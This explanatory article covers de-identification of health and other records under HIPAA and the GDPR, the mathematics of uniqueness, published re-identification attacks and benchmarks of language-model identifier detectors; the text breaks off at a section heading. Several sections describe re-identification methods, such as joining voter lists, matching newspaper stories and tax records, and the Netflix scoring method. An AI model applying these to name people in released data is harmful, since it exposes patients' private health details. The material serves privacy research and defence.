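# Language models and de-identified records: removing identities and recovering them

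## What de-identified means, and why removing names may not be enough

De-identification means removing or replacing details that could reveal whom a record describes. Hospitals, researchers and technology companies de-identify medical notes, interview transcripts and chat logs so that they can share the text, or train software on it, without exposing the people in it. The usual tools have been rules that remove anything matching a pattern, like the format of a phone number, and small programs that spot names. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also do this and take more account of context, for instance whether "Jordan" in a note is the patient or the country she had just visited.

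A model that can tell which words identify a person may also be able to work out who the person is from the words left after scrubbing. How much protection remains depends on the text, what an attacker can look up, and what the people who released the text meant by "de-identified". US and European law treat that term very differently.

### The basic terms

A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or medical record number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a birth date, postcode or job, is a detail that many people share but that can single someone out when combined with others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's joint body of privacy regulators, gives an example in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A camera films a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one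 person in a black suit has a dog.

De-identification lowers the risk that somebody recognizes the person a record describes, but it does not by itself prove that nobody can. Pseudonymization replaces identifiers with consistent stand-ins, so that one patient becomes "P-0417" in every document and anyone who holds the key can turn P-0417 back into a name. Anonymization is a much stronger claim. It means the data has been changed so that nobody can identify the people in it by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Re-identification links a de-identified or pseudonymous record back to a named person.

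### What Safe Harbor does to one record

A hypothetical patient was born on 14 March 1971, lives in ZIP code 02139 and works as a harbor pilot, guiding ships in and out of port. She has Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder in which a fatty substance builds up in cells. A hospital treated her on 3 May 2025 after a crane accident, and her name is at the top of its note.

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that note is protected health information (PHI), meaning health information tied to an identifiable person. HIPAA applies to health care providers, health plans, billing clearinghouses and the contractors who handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a sociologist's interviews or a chatbot company's logs. If a hospital de-identifies the note by either of two approved methods, HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts how the hospital uses or shares the result.

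Most of the first method, Safe Harbor, is a checklist. The text of the rule, in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lists 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, for the patient and also for her relatives, employers and household members:

- names, areas smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year, along with ages over 89;
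- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers;
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, full-face photographs, and "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

An exception for geography lets a hospital keep the first three digits of a ZIP code when more than 20,000 people live in the area covered by all ZIP codes that start with those digits. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used the 2000 census to list 17 three-digit areas that don't meet this threshold, and 021 is not on the list.

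The same regulation also allows a weaker form of stripping, the limited data set. It drops 16 kinds of what the rule calls "direct identifiers", and a hospital may share the result only for research, public health or health care operations, under an agreement that forbids the recipient to identify anyone. A limited data set is still PHI. The pilot's record comes out of the two procedures like this:

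| Detail in the note | After Safe Harbor | In a limited data set |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Gone | Gone |
| Born 14 March 1971 | 1971 | Full date stays |
| ZIP code 02139 | 021 | 02139 stays |
| Treated 3 May 2025 | 2025 | Full date stays |
| Female | Stays | Stays |
| Fabry disease | Stays | Stays |
| Crane accident | Stays, unless the hospital knows it identifies her | Stays |
| Harbor pilot | A matter of judgment | Stays |

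Coarser dates and places make people much harder to single out. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents, compared with about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code. But those estimates cover only demographic details, and the scrubbed note still describes a woman born in 1971, from the 021 area, who pilots ships, has Fabry disease and came to hospital in 2025 after an accident with a crane.

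The checklist does not name occupation, but its last item, the "unique identifying characteristic", can cover it. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record lists her as "current President of State University", an office only one person holds at a time. The rule does not settle whether jobs that are merely rare also count. Harbor pilots are more numerous, but any one port has a limited number of them, and far fewer will be women in their fifties. A careful hospital would delete the job or write "maritime worker".

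Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify the patient. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a rural clinic with the only local patient who has a rare disease. The clinic can remove all 18 categories of identifiers and still fail this requirement. HHS describes a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, which the hospital knew the press had covered. A crane accident reported in the local news would be a similar case if the hospital had seen the coverage.

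That proviso is weak because it depends on what the hospital knows, even though the risk to the patient depends on what a recipient can find out. HHS interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. Reading studies of re-identification does not give a hospital actual knowledge, because HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the skills to re-identify patients. A hospital does have it if someone has told it that the recipient owns a table or algorithm that can identify patients, or has "a readily available mechanism" for doing so. The guidance does not settle whether a general-purpose chatbot with web search is such a mechanism.

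Free text is harder to de-identify. The rule covers a doctor's prose as well as database fields, so a listed identifier must be removed wherever it is recognizable, but in prose it is often unclear what a phrase refers to. HHS gives the example of intake notes that contain the words "Newark, NJ" without context. They could be the patient's address, the site of a car crash or the location of an earlier doctor, and HHS concludes that the phrase may stay. Doctors' names may stay too. That could matter for the pilot, because few physicians specialize in Fabry disease and her physician's name would hint at where she gets her care.

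### Expert Determination

The other HIPAA method relies on an expert's judgment instead of a checklist. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must determine that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results that support this finding.

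HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk because the same data can be safe with one recipient and risky with another. It also doesn't require experts to have a particular degree or certificate. Some experts put an end date on their findings because computing power and public data sources change.

An expert reviewing the pilot's record would probably worry more about the combination of job, diagnosis and accident than about the year 1971. She could generalize the job, describe the accident only as a "workplace injury", or drop the record. She might hesitate to hide the diagnosis, since a researcher studying Fabry disease would need it. Expert Determination can therefore be stricter than Safe Harbor on some details and looser on others, such as exact treatment dates. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave a very small risk of identification.

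### The European test

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person, whoever holds it, so it covers interviews and chat logs as well as medical notes. It has no equivalent of the list of 18. Instead, under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the data holder or another person to identify them, including singling them out. What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors such as cost, time and the technology available. If no such means exist, the information is anonymous and the regulation does not apply.

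The same recital treats pseudonymized data as personal data if someone could attribute them to a person by using additional information. HIPAA is less strict and lets a hospital keep a re-identification code for a de-identified record as long as the code is not derived from information about the patient, the hospital uses it for nothing else, and the hospital does not disclose the re-identification mechanism. European law would still regard the record as personal data for that hospital.

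Under the EDPB draft's version of the test, the likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality. The "means" of identification range from reading a document or searching the web to very complex analysis, and they include hiring someone with the skills. Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it, so the same file may be anonymous for a research institute but personal for the hospital that sent it. Its status can also change over time. The board expects AI, especially agentic AI (systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own), to reduce the time and cost of re-identification and of gathering the scattered public information it needs.

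The pilot's scrubbed note could satisfy Safe Harbor and still be personal data in Europe, if an hour of web searching would identify her. The board also tells organizations not to call data "de-identified" when people in it are still identifiable, so a label that is correct under US rules could be misleading in Europe. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the existing test still applies for now.

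### Missed, inferred, named

Three different things can go wrong with a scrubbed record, and it is easy to take evidence of one for evidence of another.

A missed identifier is a detail that the scrubber should have removed but didn't, a problem that better detection would fix. For example, the scrubber deletes the pilot's name from the top of the note but overlooks it on page three, where a nurse quotes the pilot's husband, so anyone who reads that page sees the name.

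An inferred attribute is a fact the text no longer states but a reader or a model can predict from what remains. The 021 area includes Boston, so a harbor pilot who lives there probably works in Boston's port, and a reader can guess this even if the scrubber removed everything on its list. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, explain why such guesses work. A patient's identity shapes her illnesses and hobbies as well as her birth date and address, and all of these end up in the note. Scrubbing removes the birth date and address, but the illnesses and hobbies stay and still correlate with the removed details. In their example, a note with its date of birth and ZIP code blacked out still mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, which suggests an adult woman in a wealthy neighborhood. They argue that the conflict between privacy and usefulness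 is inherent, because the medical content that leaks information is also what makes the note worth sharing.

Knowing that a patient is a woman from a wealthy neighborhood does not identify her, because many women fit that description. Naming a patient requires information from outside the record, such as a list of candidates, a voter roll, or a newspaper report that names the pilot in the crane accident. Jiang and colleagues treat predicting attributes and identifying the patient as separate steps. Their model first predicted attributes from de-identified hospital notes. They then used the predictions to filter a patient database and counted a random pick from the matching group as the attacker's guess. The model predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but the best estimated chance of picking the right patient was 0.34%. That estimate assumes the attacker has a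 database of every patient, which few attackers have. It also assumes the attacker picks at random within the group, although someone could instead search online for an unusual accident described in the notes.

### Precision and recall

Researchers score both scrubbers and attackers on recall and precision. Recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share they find of everything they should find. Precision is the share of what they flag or name that is correct.

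Suppose the pilot's note contains 10 identifiers. A scrubber flags 12 passages, of which nine are identifiers and three are harmless. Its recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and its precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The missed identifier is the privacy problem. The three false alarms make the note less useful, sometimes much less. If the scrubber mistook "Fabry" for a surname, for example, it would remove the diagnosis. Some studies also report specificity, the share of harmless words left untouched. It tends to make a scrubber look good because most words in a note are harmless. If the scrubber flags three of 300 harmless words, its specificity is 99%.

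Now suppose an attacker has 100 scrubbed records, each from a different patient. He names 20 of the patients, 15 of them correctly. His precision is again 75%, but his recall is only 15%. Recall that low would be unacceptable in a scrubber, but the attacker has still identified 15 patients. The EDPB counts a technique as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset.

An attacker's precision matters because it determines whether he can act on his answers. The board's draft describes someone who infers the salaries of a large organization's staff and gets one right with confidence, but cannot tell whose. The board does not count that as identification. An attacker who gives no answer for 80 records and gets 15 of the other 20 right is in a much stronger position than one who guesses at all 100 and gets the same 15 right.

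## How linkage attacks work and how often they succeed

A linkage attack finds the name behind a de-identified record by matching it with a second source that includes names. These attacks can be cheap; the most famous one used a $20 voter list. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about how often they succeed, citing figures that range from about one record in 7,500 to nearly all records. Much of that variation arises because the figures measure different things.

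### Joining two tables

Suppose someone obtains the harbor pilot's record as a limited data set, with her full birth date and five-digit ZIP code, and breaks the agreement not to identify her. He first needs a list of named people that shares some columns with the record. A voter list may give birth date, sex and ZIP code next to each name. He joins the two tables on those three quasi-identifiers, pairing her record with every voter who has the same values, and counts the pairs. If five voters match, he can only guess among them. A single match gives him a name, but he still has to verify it, perhaps by finding out whether that voter pilots ships.

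Matches need to be verified because even one that looks perfect can be wrong. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) points out that a clerk may have mistyped a birth date or swapped two digits of a ZIP code. The list may also cover a different period from the record, and some people may have moved in between.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney carried out the best-known linkage attack. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* recounts how she learned in 1997 that medical data on Massachusetts state employees was about to circulate widely. The file had no names or addresses, but it still had birth dates, sexes and five-digit ZIP codes. She looked for the governor, William Weld, whose birth date and Cambridge address were public knowledge. Weld was the only one of the 54,805 people on the Cambridge voter list with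 his combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code, and only one record in the medical file matched it. The case influenced the design of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which helps explain why Safe Harbor removes so much detail from birth dates and ZIP codes.

### How many people are unique

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census data to find out how many other people were exposed in the same way. She estimated that 87% of Americans were probably the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full birth date. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the analysis and got lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000.

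Such numbers follow from a short calculation. Let n be the number of people in the pilot's ZIP code and B the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex, all equally likely. Each neighbor's combination differs from hers with probability 1 − 1/B, so she is unique among all n − 1 neighbors with probability (1 − 1/B)^(n−1), which is very close to exp(−n/B). With two sexes, 365 days and 79 years of birth, B is 57,670. In a ZIP code of 10,000 people, 84% of residents would be unique, and in one of 25,000, 65% would be.

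The share of people whom ZIP code, sex and birthdate identify uniquely depends heavily on the ZIP code's population. *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (Cook, 2018) assumes an average of 9,330 people, which makes Sweeney's 87% look plausible. With the 25,000 that Sweeney used in her rough calculation about Weld, the formula gives only 65%. Most people live in ZIP codes larger than average, so the lower result is probably nearer the truth.

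The two census studies also differ for coarser birth dates. These are their estimates of the share of Americans who are unique by sex, five-digit ZIP code and date of birth:

| Date of birth | Sweeney, 1990 census | Golle, 2000 census |
|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| Month and year | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Year only | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Golle could not explain the gap in the first row because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. The counting rule in Sweeney's paper probably accounts for much of it. She divided each ZIP code's residents into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 4,380 combinations. If 4,000 people of that age live in a ZIP code, all of them count as unique under her rule, although the formula above gives only about 40%. If 4,400 live there, none count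 as unique, although the formula gives about 37%. The rule therefore overstates uniqueness in bands with fewer people than combinations and understates it in bands with more, which fits the pattern in the table.

The last row shows how much Safe Harbor protects purely demographic data. Using only the year of birth reduces B from 57,670 to 158. In a ZIP code of 10,000 people, an average of about 63 residents then share each combination, and the formula gives a practically zero chance of being unique. Safe Harbor is stricter still, because its three-digit ZIP areas must hold more than 20,000 people, or about 127 per combination. The census figures are slightly above zero because people are unevenly distributed, with very few residents in some ZIP codes and few people reaching their late eighties. The 0.04% that HHS cites for Safe Harbor data matches the figure for five-digit ZIP codes in Sweeney's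 2000 paper, so it may overstate the demographic risk.

### Why a unique person may stay unnamed

As Sweeney noted in her 2000 paper, a person's details can be unique in a dataset without revealing their name. The attacker also needs a list of names, which may be incomplete. Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* says the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones raised this point about the Weld case. Voter rolls usually miss about 30% of the people in their area, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's details.

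An incomplete voter list limits the attacker in two ways. If 63% of patients are unique and 70% of them are on the list, he can correctly name at most about 44% of patients through unique matches, before allowing for errors in either source. He also can't fully trust the matches he does get. In a ZIP code of 25,000 people, a list that misses 30% leaves out 7,500, and the chance that at least one of them has the same birth date and sex as the voter he found is about 12%.

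A test on volunteers had a success rate near that 44%. The Personal Genome Project publishes its participants' DNA and health information, and about 579 of the profiles that Sweeney's team reviewed gave a ZIP code, birth date and sex. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that the team named 241 of them, or 42%, and that the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as matches. Some participants had left their own names in files they uploaded, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health law center at Harvard, published the criticism that including them inflated both the success rate and the accuracy.

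### k-anonymity

One defense against linkage is to make sure nobody in the released table is unique. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it occurs in at least k records. To reach k = 5, a hospital would coarsen or delete values until at least four other patients had the same quasi-identifiers as the pilot. *De-Identification and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA)* (Garfinkel, 2016) gives the example of a university president aged 56 who becomes a "senior administrator" aged 50 to 59. The pilot might become a transport worker born in the 1970s.

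This hides which row is hers but may still reveal her diagnosis. If all five transport workers in the group have Fabry disease, anyone who knows she is in the table learns that she has it. The hospital must also decide in advance which columns an attacker could know. If it treats the crane accident as medical content and leaves it unchanged, k-anonymity on age, sex and job does not stop someone who read about the accident in a newspaper from using it to identify the patient.

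Aloni Cohen's *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) shows that k-anonymity can fail even when a hospital treats every column as a quasi-identifier. Many k-anonymity programs coarsen the data as little as they can, to keep it useful, and this leaks information. Suppose such a program, with k = 2, releases two otherwise identical records with the age "50–59". If both people had been 56, the program would have left the exact age in place, so an attacker learns that their ages differ. If he knows that one of them is 56, he can rule out 56 for the other. Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, an attacker can combine these small leaks to undo much of the coarsening. Cohen calls this a downcoding attack.

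The proof uses data constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary hospital table would leak. Cohen also used a simpler attack on real k-anonymous data, which the online course provider edX had published about its students. Cohen identified three students by matching the data with LinkedIn profiles, where people often list the courses they have completed, and found that thousands more could be vulnerable.

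### Film ratings, phone locations and 15 attributes

k-anonymity works worst on records with many details. A person's film ratings or movements form such a long and particular list that hardly anyone else's looks similar, and coarsening them until five people look alike would destroy most of the information.

In 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names and said that subscribers probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes an attack that doesn't need exact matches. The attacker starts with rough ratings and dates for a few films the target has seen, and a program scores every record by how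 closely it matches this information.

Films with fewer ratings count more in the score. A film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. This rule guards against naming the wrong person when the target isn't in the file, a serious concern because Netflix had released the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers. The researchers tested the rule by deleting a target's record and running the program again, and the program usually found no match.

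The program singled out 99% of the records from eight ratings, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings were enough for 68% of the records if the dates were accurate to within three days. Without any dates, the program still singled out 84% if the attacker knew six of eight films from outside the 500 most popular.

In those experiments the researchers took the clues from the Netflix records themselves. They also tried the attack with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, and it found two of them in the Netflix file. The best match scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best for one user and 15 for the other. The researchers couldn't confirm these matches, though leads that large are very unlikely to be chance. Most of the other users may not have been in the file, so the test doesn't show what share of people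 an attacker could find. According to Sweeney, the attack led to action by the US Federal Trade Commission and a lawsuit that Netflix settled.

In *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone location data for 1.5 million people, recorded hourly and to the nearest antenna. Four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of them. Being near home one evening and near work the next morning would count as two points. The study measured uniqueness and did not try to name anyone.

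Many organizations release only part of their data, so Netflix's argument about samples could apply to them too. Even if only one record in a sample fits the pilot, it could belong to someone similar, and the pilot's own record may have been left out. Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, used a statistical model to estimate how likely this is. The model is fitted to the sample to capture how attributes such as age, sex and marital status go together, and then estimates the chance that nobody else in the full population has a given combination. They estimated that an attacker with 15 demographic attributes could correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

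This estimate shows that sampling is a poor defense against an attacker who already knows 15 facts about a named person, recorded the same way as in the file. It doesn't measure how many people an attacker knows that much about. Evans therefore goes too far in *anonymous until it isnt* by taking the estimate to contradict the assumption behind the whole business of selling de-identified health data.

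Identification gets harder as the candidate pool grows. With B at 57,670, the simple formula makes 84% of people unique in a pool of 10,000, 18% in a pool of 100,000 and almost nobody in a pool of a million. Actual success rates don't follow this curve, because real details are not equally common. In 2025 the same three researchers published a scaling law that fits two parameters to an identification method's results on small pools and uses them to forecast its results on large ones. This is useful for judging laboratory tests, which often use far fewer candidates than a real attacker would face.

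### Tests on data that met a standard

El Emam and colleagues screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks in which someone had re-identified real people. On average the attackers succeeded with 26% of records, or 34% for health data. These averages are very uncertain because many of the studies were small, and the 95% confidence interval for health data ran from 0 to 74%. No study of a large database had a high success rate, even though the attacks published by 2011 gave the impression that de-identification hardly worked.

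In 12 of the 14 cases, the data did not meet any recognized de-identification standard. The Massachusetts file kept full birth dates and ZIP codes. AOL released the search queries of over 650,000 users under pseudonyms but did not edit the queries, and the woman reporters identified had searched for her own name and town. Only one of the attacks on health data targeted records that complied with HIPAA, and it identified 0.013% of them.

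The US government had commissioned that test, and Garfinkel describes its stages. The team had Safe Harbor records for 15,000 Hispanic patients and a commercial marketing file of 30,000 people. The combination of sex, age and three-digit ZIP code was unique for 216 patients in the records and 84 people in the marketing file. Twenty of these combinations appeared in both groups. The team checked the 20 matches using last names, street addresses and phone numbers, and found that only two were correct.

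The attack's precision was 10% and its recall was 0.013%. An attacker without the hospital's own records would have had 20 names, 18 of them wrong, and no way to tell from the data which two were right. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* lists a similar exercise on the UK Labour Force Survey, in which 6 of 50 suspected matches were correct when the attackers used information from the web and 14 of 50 were correct when they used commercial data.

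These results support the view that critics have exaggerated the danger. *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy* (Barth-Jones, 2016) lists the claim that de-identification "doesn't work" as a misconception about HIPAA data.

Still, one test is weak evidence for a national standard. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works, and warned that unpublished attacks could raise or lower the averages. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) later disclosed that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company. Researchers still rely on the 0.013% figure. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* cites it but notes that none of the six health attacks in the review involved clinical text, which attackers can now target with language models.

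Sweeney objects that the government team only repeated her attack on Weld, using data redacted under HIPAA rules that were written with that attack in mind, so a low success rate was to be expected. The test could not show what would happen if an attacker used something other than demographics.

### Newspapers and house sizes

Sweeney then ran attacks of that kind. She paid $50 for Washington State's file of 648,384 hospitalizations in 2011. It had no names but included each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. She searched local newspapers for stories about people in hospital, mostly after car crashes and assaults. A typical story included a name, age, home town, hospital and date, and she got the ZIP code and month of birth from public records. The crane accident in the pilot's note is the sort of event such stories cover.

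Of 81 people in the stories, 35 each matched exactly one hospital record. A reporter reached eight of these people, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. About a third of the 35 records contained sensitive details unrelated to the news stories, such as venereal disease or drug dependency. Sweeney also gave a temporary worker with no technical training five cases that the program had failed to match. The worker found the right record for all five in two days by searching the web. One of the five was a skydiver whose other press coverage revealed that he lived out of state.

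Washington's file was far more detailed than Safe Harbor allows. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the method in Maine and Vermont, then reduced the data to what they took to be the Safe Harbor level. The number of people matched fell from 69 of 244 to 8 (about 3%) in Maine, and from 16 of 47 to 5 (about 11%) in Vermont. The reduction prevented most of the matches, but some were still possible using the hospital, the patient's age and the injury.

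Both of the lower figures need caution because the team did not contact any patients and assumed that its matches were as accurate as Washington's. In Maine, it also kept the names of cities with more than 20,000 people. Safe Harbor allows a large enough three-digit ZIP area but no city, so the data was slightly more detailed than the rule permits.

Maine's 3% and the government's 0.013% have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show that newspapers make the attack hundreds of times more effective. The government test counted successes among all the records in the file. Counted that way, Maine's eight matches out of 105,808 hospitalizations come to about 0.008%. The 3% is the chance that an attacker finds a particular person when he already knows from the news that she went to hospital. It is the more relevant figure if the attacker is an employer or relative curious about one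 patient. A hospital worried about someone naming patients in bulk would care more about the share of all records matched.

The highest success rate on data at the Safe Harbor level comes from an environmental study that measured pollutants in the air and dust of 50 California homes. Its researchers wanted to know whether they could safely share the data. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues split into attackers, who did not know the participants' names, and scorers, who did. The attackers knew from the study's publications which communities it covered, so they searched a few neighborhoods instead of a three-digit ZIP area. They bought tax records that listed the size and layout of each house, and used a data broker's website to find out who had lived there.

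In one neighborhood, Atchison Village, this gave the attackers 1,290 adult residents, including all 32 of the study's participants there. They matched the records on house details, year of birth, year of moving in, sex and race, and correctly named eight of the 32. When the scorers replaced exact years of birth with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the attackers named only one.

When birth years were given as ranges, the attackers did not correctly name anyone in the rural community of Bolinas. It had looked more vulnerable because 90% of its houses had a unique combination of bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. But the attackers' housing data was almost ten years newer than the study, and their list of residents included only five of the ten participants.

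## How language models find identifiers, and how many they miss

A hospital can remove names from a table by deleting a column, but it has to find the names in a doctor's note before it can remove them. The best detectors now find 95% to 99% of the identifiers in notes like those they were built for, about as many as a careful human reader. They often do much worse on notes from another hospital or on unfamiliar kinds of names. Even a detector that finds 98% of identifiers would miss at least one in about a third of notes that contain 20.

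### Spans, taggers and text generators

A detector takes in text and returns spans, which are stretches of text with a start, an end and usually a category. In "Seen by Dr. Okafor on 3 May 2025", it might mark "Okafor" as a name and "3 May 2025" as a date. Another program then removes or replaces whatever the detector marked.

The oldest detectors combine pattern-matching rules with lists of names and places. They are fast, and a programmer can see why they flagged a word. But they miss anything nobody wrote a rule for, such as a hospital's internal phone extensions, and they often mistake ordinary words for names.

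Taggers are small language models that label each word as a type of identifier, such as a name or date, or as harmless. They learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, and they use the words on both sides of each word as context. Many are based on BERT, a model Google released in 2018.

Large generative models, the kind behind chatbots, can find identifiers from written instructions and perhaps a few examples. In some setups, the model rewrites the whole note with the identifiers masked, so it may change other words by mistake. In others, the model only lists the identifiers, and an ordinary program then searches the note for them and ignores any that aren't there.

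*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a US hospital database. The summaries were already de-identified, so the researchers filled the blanks with invented names, dates and addresses.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyDeid (rules and lists) | 68% | 67% | 4,490 |
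| ClinicalBERT (small tagger, trained on 1,000 summaries) | 99% | 99% | 2,446 |
| Llama-8B (larger model, trained as a tagger on the same summaries) | 97% | 97% | 423 |
| Llama-70B (large model, prompted with one example) | 97% | 75% | 10 |

The large model was over 200 times slower than ClinicalBERT and raised many more false alarms, so these figures give no reason to use it. But the test favored the trained models, because their training and test notes came from the same hospital and the same software had generated the fake identifiers in both.

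Taggers are often less accurate on notes from outside the institution that supplied their training data. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) describes a tagger trained on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital. It found 98.9% of the identifying text in other notes from that hospital but only 87.0% in notes from a Belgian general practice. The same model trained only on synthetic notes found slightly less at the hospital (96.1%) but more at the practice (90.3%), perhaps because it was less closely fitted to one hospital's notes.

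### Prompted models

The main appeal of a prompted model is that it needs no marked-up notes from the hospital. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested five such models and four specialized systems on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford's hospitals. Two clinicians had marked the identifiers in every record and settled their disagreements by discussion.

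Microsoft's Azure de-identification service did best among the automated tools, with 95.0% recall and 92.8% precision. GPT-4, given ten examples, had 92.4% recall and 87.4% precision. A single clinician, scored against a more senior colleague, found 98.6% of the identifying words with 96.7% precision. Microsoft supplied its service free and a Microsoft grant paid for the computing, though the researchers say the company had no part in designing the study.

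The small general models were close to useless. Llama-3-8B found 99% of the identifying words only because it flagged so much text. At best, about 8% of what it flagged was identifying. Gemma-7B invented medical histories and treatment advice.

GPT-4's results also depended on the type of report. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general pathology reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on X-ray reports of bones and joints, which are free-form and mention many fractures named after people.

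Those models date from early 2024. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. The best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. TiDE, a Stanford tool that combines rules with a tagger, reached 75.9% recall, but the researchers withheld the list of each patient's known identifiers that it normally receives. On a second set of notes with fewer local abbreviations, TiDE reached about 97% recall with or without the list, so the large models' advantage seems to depend heavily on the notes.

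Many of the identifiers Sonnet missed were ones an outsider would be unlikely to recognize, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its towers. When the researchers added four such categories to the prompt, misses of this kind fell from 61 to 13, but precision fell from 88% to 81% because the model removed more harmless text. The researchers had found the categories by studying errors on the same 100 notes, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. They also tried 14 arrangements in which several models voted or checked one another's work, but none had a higher F1 than a single well-written prompt.

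### Keeping the notes inside the hospital

Many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers or a cloud company's. To use one, a hospital has to send out the data it is trying to protect, which data agreements and hospital policies often forbid. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, ruled out GPT-4, arguing that sending health information to outside servers breaks many data protection rules, including the GDPR and HIPAA. However, HIPAA does not always forbid this. Palacios and colleagues used hosted models under a HIPAA contract that stops the provider from keeping the notes or training on them, though not every hospital can negotiate such terms.

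Dorémus and colleagues instead trained small open models to mask identifiers in emergency notes from Bordeaux University Hospital, because prompting alone achieved nothing useful. Triage nurses had typed the notes in a hurry, with many abbreviations. The models learned from 6,097 notes in which experts had marked the identifiers. They had to rewrite each note with every identifier masked or, if they found none, return only the word "ANONYMOUS". The best model, Mistral 7B, found 96.3% of the identifiers in 3,000 test notes, with 97.2% precision. Most failures involved places, especially the names of clinics and care homes. The hospital can't share the trained model, because someone might extract patients' notes from it.

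Cost is another obstacle to using hosted models. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SHIELD* that running Stanford's whole archive of clinical text through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost about $694,000. Nearly all of that would pay for output, because they expected the model's formatted answers to be more than three times as long as the notes. Running a large model locally avoids this charge but can be very slow. The archive holds about 100 billion words, assuming six characters per word. At the speeds Zambare and colleagues measured, processing it on one machine would take Llama-70B more than 300 years and ClinicalBERT about 16 months.

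The Stanford team's solution was distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's output. Gemini marked the identifiers in about 13,000 notes, and the team used the marked notes to train a tagger with 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The team tested both models on 1,381 other notes, chosen to cover many kinds of patients and documents. Gemini's recall, averaged over nine categories, was 0.90, and the tagger's was 0.81.

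A student model is unlikely to learn to find identifiers that its teacher misses. None of the four large models in the test found more than 66% of locations, and the student found 55%. The student found 79% of hospital names in Stanford's notes but only 39% in i2b2, an older benchmark from outside Stanford.

### Combining detectors

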